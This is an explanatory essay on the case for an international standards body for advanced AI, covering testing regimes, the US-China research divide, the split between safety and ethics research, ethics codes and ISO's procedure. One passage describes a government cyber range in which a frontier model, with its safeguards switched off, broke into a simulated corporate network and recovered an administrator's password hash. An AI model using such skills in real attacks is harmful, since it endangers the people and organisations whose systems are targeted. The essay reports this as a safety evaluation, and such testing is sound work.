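# The Divided AI Research Community and the Case for an International Standards Body for Advanced AI

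## What is a standard, and what would an international standards body for advanced AI do?

An international standards body for advanced AI would be an organisation, recognised by many countries, that sets common rules for how developers design and test the most capable AI systems. No such body exists. Developers write their own safety policies, a few governments run testing institutes, and older organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish technical documents about AI, but none of them has authority over the others.

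The idea reached heads of government at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, where Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, asked for a standards body under American leadership (Brookings, *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable*, 2026). But people who ask for "a body" may mean a panel of scientists, a test laboratory, or an agency that can keep a product off the market. These would need very different powers, and different people would object to them.

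### Frontier models and their design

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because the frontier moves, rules for such models need a threshold, and proposals define it differently. Some use the amount of computing power that went into training. Hassabis would use scores on a set of benchmarks, meaning fixed test problems, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. A policy brief, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), adopts a definition of a frontier system as a highly capable model that could have sufficiently dangerous abilities. These criteria cover different models, because a developer may train a strong model with little computing power, and a model that excels at mathematics may be mediocre at hacking.

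Engineers design a model's behaviour indirectly, by choosing training data and an objective (the score that training raises step by step), from which the behaviour emerges. A rule about design can therefore cover the data and the objective, the behaviour the developer intends (such as which requests the model should refuse), the safeguards around the model, and the tests before release. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of what safety rules might contain: training methods that restrict dangerous capabilities, risk assessments before training or deployment, protection against misuse and theft of the model, and monitoring after release.

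Countries will probably find it easier to agree on safeguards than on intended behaviour. There is no dispute over whether models should be protected from theft comparable to the one over what counts as fair. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness in language models as a test case. One interviewee pointed to the American "four-fifths rule", which treats a hiring process as suspect if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the group with the highest rate. The interviewee said that a standard based on this rule would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom.

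### What counts as a standard

ISO and its sister organisation for electrical technology, the IEC, define a standard as a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus and that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi adopt the same definition. Organisations that write standards by a formal procedure are called standards development organisations. Under this definition, a company's safety policy is not a standard, because nobody outside the company had to agree to it. In political debate, people use the word more loosely, for almost any rule that experts write and companies follow.

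A technical specification often supplies the detail that a standard leaves out. For a shipping container the standard is enough, since a manufacturer can build from the dimensions and performance requirements it sets. Roberts and Ziosi argue that a standard alone is not enough for AI. A standard might require a developer to evaluate a model for dangerous abilities, but somebody still has to write the test questions and rewrite them when models improve.

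A standard can cover a product's properties, an organisation's process, or a method of measurement. The British Standards Institution (BSI) writes standards and also sells assessments, which now cover nearly the full range, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. It certifies a company's AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001, a process standard. It also assesses how well a developer controls the risks of a particular product, and measures the performance of finished applications such as chatbots on criteria like correctness and toxicity.

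Standards for management systems, product testing and measurement are easy to confuse, and the confusion can be harmful. An auditor who certifies a management system has examined procedures and records, so the company may hold a valid certificate and still release a dangerous model. Experts told Roberts and Ziosi that language models change so often that a certificate for the model itself might lose its value shortly after issue, and that certifying the organisation may work better. The 2024 policy brief groups measurement with product testing because the two overlap so much for frontier models. One reason to separate them is that two governments can agree on how to measure a model's skill at hacking but disagree completely on how much skill is too much.

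### Checking and enforcing

Conformity assessment means demonstrating that something meets stated requirements. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official ISO/IEC vocabulary, applies the term to products, processes, designs, data, people and organisations, and classifies assessments by who carries them out. A developer that vouches for its own model issues a declaration, while a certificate must come from a body independent of both the developer and the users. If the developer hires a consultant and controls the consultant's work, the result is still a declaration.

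An accreditation body examines the testers and certifiers themselves and attests that they are competent, impartial and consistent. Certifiers can suspend or withdraw a certificate. A certificate does not by itself create any legal guarantee.

A regulator is a public authority with legal power to make or enforce rules. The American car-safety agency, for example, crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the data, and then sets national standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with the far looser arrangements for AI. A self-regulatory organisation does similar work but is funded by the industry. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices Wall Street firms under government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three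 companies plan an authority on the same model.

### The jobs that "a body" runs together

Ho and colleagues list eight functions that international institutions for AI could perform. A later survey, *International AI institutions*, sorts proposals for such institutions into seven models, including emergency response and joint research. Six functions matter most to the dispute about a standards body. The table's comparisons with climate science and vaccines come from Ho and colleagues.

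| Function | What it produces | A body that does comparable work |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | Reports on what experts agree about risks and benefits | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Writing standards | Documents that set requirements or methods | ISO and the IEC |
| Testing | Measurements of a particular model | The US car-safety agency, with its crash tests |
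| Certifying | A statement that a model or company meets a standard | BSI and other certification bodies |
| Enforcing | Fines, bans or exclusion from a market | National bank regulators |
| Sharing access or benefits | Models, computing power or training for countries that lack them | Gavi, the vaccine alliance |

One organisation could do several of these jobs, but each job can fail in a different way. Ho and colleagues expect politicisation to be a problem for a scientific panel. A body that writes standards has to keep up with a fast-changing technology and persuade countries to take part. A body that shares access must hand out systems that people can also use for harm, which conflicts with any work the same organisation does to contain them. A precedent for one function is therefore weak evidence for another. For example, the climate panel's record in summarising science is little help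 in judging whether an AI agency could stop a release.

Ho and colleagues add a more intrusive function, control over inputs such as chips and data. They surveyed the field in 2023 and found early standards from ISO and the IEC, but little oversight, certification or help with implementation.

### One requirement, from text to consequence

Suppose an international body adopted a single sentence: "Test every frontier model for cyberattack skill before release." None has, and the nearest real counterpart is US Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026).

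Somebody must first define the test and decide which models have to take it. The order tells several agencies to build a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may therefore need some version of the test to learn whether its model falls under the testing scheme. The administration finalised the accompanying framework for developers in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There is an obvious reason to keep a test of hacking capabilities secret, but secrecy also prevents foreign governments from adopting the test or even judging it.

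The best current example of a test whose details are public is Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional research company. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built it with the security company SpecterOps. AISI is an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced models. In the test, described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model starts on a machine with network access but no login credentials for the company's systems. It succeeds if it recovers the scrambled form of one administrator's password, which gives control of the research division's Windows computers. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

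A standard would have to specify every condition in that description. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no human defenders responded to the attack. A larger budget or better software tools around the model might have produced a stronger result. If a standards body left these conditions open, nobody could compare results from different laboratories.

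Someone must then run the test, either the developer, which would be assessing its own work, or a government office, which needs developers to hand over their models. Developers in the United States do this under voluntary agreements. The American testing centre, CAISI, announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The centre, since renamed, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. An international requirement would need laboratories with this kind of access in more than two countries, or an agreement on mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's results and the developer tests only once.

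Such an agreement depends on somebody checking the tester, because even a capable laboratory makes mistakes. AISI itself disclosed that a misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Under the American order, the NSA both sets the threshold and decides who has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no qualified outsider able to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, which the proposal calls manageable because these centres already have the staff and secure facilities. The centres would be independent of the developers but less so of the government, since they work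 under contract to the defence department, which includes the NSA. That may be good enough for the United States, but China or the European Union could reasonably want a different assessor.

Finally, a standard must define failure, which is surprisingly hard. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, but Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that the public version has guardrails against cyberattacks that the tested version lacked. A measurement cannot settle whether a model fails because it has the skill or only if an ordinary user can use that skill. The body needs a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stricter rules begin, and someone with the power to apply those rules.

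In the United States, different bodies hold those powers and the testing expertise. The order rules out any mandatory licence for new models, and nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to heed the testing centre, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Yet the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days beforehand, but that presidential advisers and business leaders had much more influence on the outcome than its evaluations did. So a government can act on a dangerous model without an agreed standard, even when test results have little bearing on the decision. An enforceable standard would mainly serve to tie government action to those results.

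### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Most standards are voluntary when published. Companies follow some of them anyway because their products wouldn't work otherwise, as when a railway wagon has to fit the gauge of the track. Roberts and Ziosi explain that AI safety standards mostly lack this incentive, because they protect other people and the developer's product works without them. Developers therefore need some other pressure to follow them.

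Law is the most direct source. A legislature can write a standard into a statute, or it can presume that a company complies if it follows standards from designated bodies, as the European Union's AI Act does with the official European standards bodies. The company can still prove compliance in another way. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, takes a different approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) describes a system in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify the claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. This approach makes disclosure compulsory without waiting for an agreed standard.

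Customers and insurers can push developers to get certified even when no law requires it. A government that buys only certified systems makes certification compulsory for anyone who wants to sell to it, and an insurer that refuses to cover uncertified systems has similar leverage. Biometric Update reports growing demand from buyers, investors and insurers for independent evidence about AI products. Roberts and Ziosi are more doubtful about how far this pressure can go. In some industries a few dominant buyers can impose certification on their suppliers, but general-purpose AI has customers across the whole economy, and few of them can dictate terms to a frontier developer.

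Making market access depend on compliance is the strongest way to enforce a standard short of criminal law. The AI Act requires independent assessment of some high-risk systems before they can be sold in the EU, though the EU has postponed the requirements for one large group of them, including biometric identification, to December 2027. Hassabis has proposed phasing in a similar requirement in the United States. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the American market, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

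An international body cannot itself bar anyone from a market, so it must rely on those who can. Brookings points to two precedents in finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, can have a country blacklisted in financial markets, while the Basel III rules on bank capital take effect because national regulators enforce them. World Trade Organization rules apply weaker pressure by encouraging governments to base their technical regulations on international standards, with broad exceptions. Brookings concludes that a standard without enforcement is only a suggestion. This looks about right for safety rules that cost a developer money and mainly protect other people, though it is too strong as a general claim, as the railway gauge shows.

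There is still a case for waiting before making rules binding. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it does not want to mandate requirements, but hopes to develop practices that could later inform formal standards. Singer and colleagues describe the dilemma behind such caution: early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting leaves the public exposed. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. A legislature that had written that test into law would now have one too easy for the newest models. It would do better to name an organisation to keep the test up to date, though this would give that organisation considerable power.

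## How divided is the international AI research community?

An organisation that keeps an international test up to date needs experts from several countries who share their methods and accept each other's judgement. AI researchers still do a good deal of this, but national politics, commercial secrecy and a long quarrel over which harms matter most make it harder. No professional body can settle disputes or discipline researchers. For a standards body, secrecy is probably a worse problem than the rivalry between the United States and China, which gets most of the attention.

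### American and Chinese researchers

America and China produce so much of the world's AI research that the relationship between them matters more than any other, and by some measures it is weakening. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that joint American and Chinese work on AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Zhang sees two clusters forming, one around each country. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in the international share of machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to reduced collaboration between the two countries.

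The share of a country's papers written with foreign co-authors can fall even while the number of such papers rises. Suppose Chinese scientists write 100 papers in one year, 20 of them with foreigners, and 200 papers a few years later, 25 of them with foreigners. The international share falls from 20% to 12.5%. Something like this seems to have happened across Chinese science. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that China's international share fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 fields it analysed, by between 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. Security policy can hardly explain why psychology fell furthest, and the paper attributes much of the decline to the growth of research inside China.

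Counts of joint papers suggest that collaboration between American and Chinese AI researchers has stalled but not collapsed. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* cites a Stanford figure that the number of joint publications roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in the final year. ETO, an observatory that tracks emerging technology, found growth of about 3% in its own data, with each country still the other's largest partner. Some researchers describe a much worse climate today. Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that there are very few collaborations, if any, and that people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university.

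Only some countries outside the United States and China have picked a side. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) traced ties between countries from 2000 to 2021. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while Japan, Canada, Italy, Australia, France and Spain built stronger ties with both.

A real split would probably do some harm to AI research. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* draws the conclusion in its title from data on more than 350,000 AI scientists and 5 million papers. This doesn't prove that collaboration improves the work, since strong researchers may find foreign partners more easily.

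The clearest change is in where researchers work. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), covers 10,280 researchers who had papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Of these, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, as InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) reports. In 2022 the figures were 27% and 46%. Among researchers with a first degree from China, 69% now work there, up from 57%.

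AI researchers still move between countries, however. The United States remains the top destination for those who work abroad, and the Chinese-educated share of its AI researchers rose by four percentage points. Some Chinese researchers also return home after working abroad. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, relaying an analysis by The Economist, puts the rate of return at 28% in 2025, up from 12% in 2019. Returnees at least know their American counterparts, but if more Chinese researchers spend their whole careers at home, fewer will have worked alongside the people they would have to negotiate a standard with.

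### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

In March 2026 a NeurIPS rule briefly turned this slow drift into open conflict. The conference's handbook, published on 23 March, barred papers from anyone on a US sanctions list or affiliated with someone on it. The list includes 873 Chinese entities, according to *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference, was among the companies affected.

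Two days later the China Computer Federation called on researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and working for it. Other Chinese societies followed. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientific professionals, said it would no longer fund trips to the conference or count its 2026 papers in funding decisions, as The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026) reports.

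NeurIPS backed down the same day. The Transmitter explains that the handbook had linked to a US Treasury search tool that covers more sanctions than the conference has to apply. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and welcomed papers from "all compliant institutions and individuals". Dagens' *China boycotts US AI conference* reports that the Computer Federation accepted the apology, but the Association kept its boycott.

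The evidence that the dispute reduced submissions is anecdotal. One Chinese scientist, who had helped oversee reviewing at NeurIPS in earlier years, told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared for their careers. Another was undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in different regions and companies. Both spoke in April, before the May deadline, and people's intentions at that stage don't reliably predict whether they will submit.

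At ICLR, the next big conference, held in late April, Chinese institutions accounted for about 40% of author affiliations on poster papers and 30% on the more selective oral papers, according to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026). The American shares were about 30% and 40%. Researchers from both countries still use the same venue, but they submitted these papers before the dispute began, so the figures don't settle how divided the community is now.

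The longer-term effect may be larger. Chinese scientific bodies have since asked the organisers of domestic conferences how those conferences could become more competitive. If they do, Chinese researchers will have less reason to put up with foreign rules, including those of a standards body.

### What companies no longer publish

University scientists used to build many of the leading models, but now they mostly study models that companies have built. Industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, according to a United Nations University summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field.

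Companies also disclose less about these models. Virtual Uncle, a website that summarised the same report, says 80 of the 95 most notable models released in 2025 came without training code. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped disclosing how much data they use and how long training takes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they reveal, fell from 58 to 40.

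This matters directly for rules that depend on computing power. Outsiders can estimate the computation behind a model in two ways. They can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of training, or they can use a rule of thumb:

computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Without knowing the length of training or the amount of data, an outsider can't do either calculation and has to take the developer's word on whether a model crosses a threshold.

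Research still passes between companies and everyone else. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the share of conference papers written jointly by companies and universities was flat from 2010 to 2017 and then rose until about 2021. Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in Beijing, topped its list of industrial institutions. Those figures stop before the commercial race that followed ChatGPT, so they may overstate how much companies and universities collaborate now. Many researchers also post papers on preprint servers, where anyone can read them, while they wait for a conference's decision.

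Open-weight models are the best evidence against such a division. Their developers publish the finished parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, test and modify the models. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Chinese companies regularly release such models soon after American companies advance the frontier. Delip Rao of the University of Pennsylvania told The Wire China that innovations from DeepSeek and from Alibaba's Qwen models have changed practice across the industry. A British or Indian laboratory can therefore examine a strong Chinese model without asking permission, but it cannot see how the developer chose the training data or what the developer tried and abandoned unless the developer publishes that too.

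### Safety and ethics researchers

AI safety and AI ethics researchers are also divided, for reasons that have little to do with borders or trade secrets. Safety researchers mostly study how to control very capable systems and prevent catastrophes, while ethics researchers mostly study present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Many ethics researchers think speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is already hurting. Some engineers reply that calls for "justice" are too vague to build into a model.

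In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure the distance between safety and ethics researchers. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model discard papers on other subjects, which left 6,442. They classified papers that matched only safety terms as pure safety, those that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They sorted authors the same way and then looked at who writes with whom.

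Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp. If pure safety and pure ethics authors chose partners at random, the figure would be about 50%, so researchers do prefer their own side. But the result covers only part of the field. The separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) yield exactly 83.1% overall if authors with a mixed record are left out, and those authors make up 51% of the 4,564 people in the network. One stray keyword can put an author in the mixed group, so the true overlap is probably smaller, but a claim about collaboration across the field should still include these authors.

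Roytburg and Miller also warn that the link between the camps depends on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. (They refer to 5% of papers in the abstract, but their results are for authors.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Almost any network with a few very prolific authors would look fragile by this measure.

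The camps are also not very far apart. Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, which is less than the 21.5% expected by chance but slightly more than the 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers.

The stronger evidence of a split concerns what safety and ethics researchers study. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, with a narrower definition of safety. Safety grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics. Most papers of both kinds appear at the same large technical conferences, but they use different evidence. About 94% of safety papers use automated metrics, and only 1% use data from human participants, compared with 10% of ethics papers. About 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts.

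Silva argues that the safety field has in effect decided whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. Part of this divide comes from Silva's own definitions, which normally class research on social bias in language models as ethics. But of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe the harm in the vocabulary of safety, and that count doesn't depend on how Silva classed them. Some of the others found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, work badly for speakers of African American English, a problem people would miss if they tested a filter only for what it blocks.

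Silva found only 28 papers on controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, and biological risk, or 1.3% of all safety papers. A frontier standard would most need agreed methods on these subjects. Companies and state testing institutes publish work on them elsewhere, but much of it does not go through conference peer review.

### A field without licences

Doctors disagree about many things, but a medical board can take away a doctor's licence, and practising without one is usually a crime. American states also license engineers and reserve certain work for them, such as approving the plans of many public structures, but exemptions let most engineers in manufacturing work without a licence. Licensing never became common in software. The council that writes the American engineering licensing exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019,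 after fewer than a hundred people had taken it.

AI researchers don't need a licence. The two large computing and engineering societies, the ACM and the IEEE, have codes of ethics and can expel members who break them, but an expelled member can still train frontier models. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a non-profit founded in 2024 and based in Paris, tries to bring the safety and ethics camps together through research, conferences and policy work. Its president is the computer scientist Stuart Russell. IASEAI can try to persuade researchers but has no power to bar them. Roytburg and Miller point out that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

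Other organisations have more power over a researcher's career. Employers decide what staff may publish, conferences decide whose work to accept, and funders decide which papers count towards funding. The Chinese boycott of NeurIPS came closer to professional discipline than anything in the ACM's code, though it was meant to defend Chinese institutions rather than punish misconduct.

One advantage of a licence is that an engineer who must personally sign a design can refuse, and the employer cannot ask an unlicensed colleague to sign instead. But hundreds of people may contribute to a frontier model, and it is hard to say whose signature should count. Each country would also issue its own licences, which could make it harder for researchers to move abroad.

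### Agreement across borders

Scientists from rival countries have already agreed on some substantive issues. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, they endorsed several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and that none should help people build weapons of mass destruction.

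The Singapore Consensus of 2025 went into more technical detail. More than 100 participants from 11 countries, including people from leading companies and Chinese institutions, set out shared research priorities for building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Competitors can share this kind of work because an accident at one company hurts the others too.

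Both efforts relied on people who already wanted to cooperate. Neither set a threshold at which a developer must stop or named anyone to enforce one. Both also dealt mainly with safety in the narrower sense. A Chinese and an American safety researcher may agree on a research agenda more easily than either would with an ethics researcher at their own institution.

### What a standards body could mend

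The split between safety and ethics is the easiest to narrow in practice. Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat social groups fairly. A standards body could adopt such a test without asking anyone to change their priorities. The body could not decide how to divide money between preventing extinction and preventing discrimination, because that is a dispute about values.

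To reduce secrecy, an international standards body could specify what developers must disclose and give approved assessors access to information that competitors may not see. This would help assessors far more than science, because other researchers still could not replicate the work. It would not bring frontier models back to universities, which cannot afford to train them. The body could also set qualifications for people who test models, but only governments could make a licence compulsory.

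National borders would be the hardest division for a standards body to overcome. It could give American and Chinese experts a regular place to compare methods, but it could not lift sanctions or issue visas, and the law that caused problems for NeurIPS could affect it too. In 2019, after Washington restricted trade with Huawei, the IEEE barred the company's employees from reviewing papers for its journals, then reversed itself within days. Governments can make exceptions, however. In 2020 the US Commerce Department changed its export rules so that American companies could share technology with Huawei while writing standards, because it feared they were losing influence over those standards. A body for frontier AI might have to rely on governments having the same motive.

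## Who writes ethics codes and technical standards for AI today?

AI already has many standards committees and hundreds of ethics codes, but no organisation decides which of them a developer must follow. A company can endorse UNESCO's principles, hold a certificate under an ISO standard and send its models to a British government laboratory, but none of the three organisations will check whether the company meets the others' requirements.

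### Ethics codes

Anyone can publish an ethics code, and by 2019 companies, ministries, a trade union federation and a political party had done so. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether these codes agreed. No register existed, so the researchers started from four web pages that listed some codes, went through Google results for six search phrases, and followed references from one document to the next. By late April 2019 they had found 84 codes. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, and two then grouped the tags into 11 principles.

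Transparency came up in 73 of the 84 documents, justice or fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Only 14 mentioned sustainability, and only six mentioned solidarity. No principle appeared in every document, and the high counts for the top five don't necessarily mean that the world was close to agreement on them.

The ethics codes used the same words to mean different things. Those that called for transparency differed on whether developers should disclose a system's source code, its use of data, its limitations, or the money invested in it. Data protection offices mostly wanted audits, while companies mostly proposed technical fixes. Some codes held developers responsible, while others named "institutions" or "industry", and they also differed on whether an AI system could itself bear responsibility.

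Some of the principles also conflict. A larger and more varied dataset can make a model less biased, but collecting it may leave people with less control over their own data. Jobin and colleagues found no agreement on which principle should take priority then, or on who should enforce any of them.

Two governments can endorse the same principle and draw opposite policies from it. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from an earlier survey. A 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standardisation accepted that AI might gather more information about people than they had agreed to share, and did not treat this as a breach of privacy. An Indian government discussion paper argued that the public must first learn enough about data collection to give real consent. A survey that counts principles would list both papers as supporting privacy.

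Corrêa and colleagues also reviewed a larger set of 200 documents from 37 countries, almost a third of them from 2018 alone. Of these, 98% offered guidance without legal obligation, while 4.5% proposed binding rules (a document could do both). Even among government documents, only 18.7% proposed binding rules. Just 2% of the 200 documents included practical tools for applying their principles. Nearly half dealt only with the problems of existing systems, such as discrimination and opaque decisions, so they offer little guidance on whether a future model could help someone build a weapon.

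Neither survey can show worldwide agreement, even on wording. Jobin and colleagues found no codes from individual African or South American countries. The later team read five languages, none of them Chinese, and found 11 documents from China and one from Africa. They suspect that their choice of languages explains part of the gap. *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, another analysis of 200 guidelines, found transparency in 82.5% of them, labour rights in 19.5% and children's rights in 6%. It also sorts its material under 17 principles, so the two collections probably overlap substantially, which makes the result a weak independent check.

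Governments continue to issue guidelines. The OECD, which tracks AI policies, lists Egyptian guidelines that took effect in 2026 and are also non-binding. Companies seem less willing to commit to a particular text. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) found that few commit publicly to an AI governance framework.

### UNESCO and the OECD

Two codes carry more weight than the rest because governments negotiated them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They cover inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. More than 40 governments have signed up to them. China has not, but in 2019 the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's.

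The OECD text has no legal force, but governments copy it. In its collection of national principles, the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* reproduces the list from Brazil's AI strategy, which follows the OECD's headings almost word for word. This may be the most influence a voluntary code can have. Brazil and Britain could still require completely different tests under a shared heading such as "robustness, security and safety".

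UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) has broader support. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* calls it the only text that all 194 states have adopted. This slightly overstates its support, since the United States was outside UNESCO in 2021, rejoined in 2023, and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. The Recommendation asks governments, among other things, not to use AI for mass surveillance or for scoring citizens' behaviour. Governments are also asked to report on what they have done, but no court or committee can rule that a member has broken the Recommendation.

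### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026 King Charles III presented the newest code, the Dumfries House Principles on AI, at Buckingham Palace. He had brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September to see whether they could support a common set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that promotes ties with the United States, then ran confidential discussions to finish the text. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors, and names no Chinese companies.

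Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) lists all ten principles. They describe AI as an essential engine of human progress, call for prudence at the frontier, and keep humans responsible when the stakes are highest. Under the principles, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and people should share its benefits and burdens fairly. Infobae's list includes four of the five themes that Jobin and colleagues found most often, but not the fifth, privacy.

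The text is more specific about extreme risks than most older codes. It calls for absolute limits on biological weapons, on AI systems that copy themselves without human control, and on attacks against critical systems. It also acknowledges that these limits will need an international agreement, which the companies cannot make. The wording is less specific about how to divide responsibility. The National quotes the line that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". If a hospital misuses a chatbot that its developer tested badly, the hospital and the developer can both accept this sentence and still disagree about who pays.

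The principles are not binding. The Ditchley Foundation states that they do not prescribe a regulatory system, and its release mentions no body to monitor the companies. They may still be useful as a public promise that critics can quote back. Stuart Russell, who heads the safety and ethics association IASEAI, welcomed them but told the BBC that companies cannot go on deciding alone what happens. Sir John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, said that engineers now have to put the principles into practice by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and by testing and monitoring it. The formal standards bodies do roughly this work.

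### How a draft becomes an ISO standard

The main international committee on AI standards is SC 42, which ISO and the IEC set up in 2018. It held its first meeting in Beijing, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat. Its members are national standards bodies, one for each country, so companies have no vote of their own. About 40 members participate fully, including those of the United States, China, Russia, India and the United Kingdom, and roughly 25 more observe.

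A standard normally passes through five steps:

1. A national body or the committee proposes a project. It goes ahead if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and, in a committee of this size, at least five promise to supply experts.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft. National bodies nominate the experts, who are supposed to give their own technical judgement and not their country's position.
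3. The committee's members comment on the draft, and the working group revises it until no important party still objects strongly. The committee can skip this step.
4. All the national members of ISO and the IEC can then vote, over 12 weeks. The draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count, and neither does a "no" without technical reasons.
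5. If the comments led to technical changes, the members vote again under the same rule, on a final text that they can accept or reject but not rewrite. Otherwise ISO can publish at once.

Suppose 40 countries vote at the fourth step, 30 of them participating members. The draft passes if at least 20 of those 30 vote for it and no more than 10 of the 40 vote against it. The United States and China have one vote each, the same as Luxembourg, so neither can pass or block a standard alone.

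The vote comes late, however, and working group members have more say over what a standard requires. National bodies rely on volunteers, and large companies can pay for more of them. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, reports in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that civil-society groups, small firms and many delegations from poorer countries lack the money and time to take part, which gives big technology companies disproportionate influence. The report puts the usual time from proposal to publication at 18 to 36 months, which may be too slow for frontier models.

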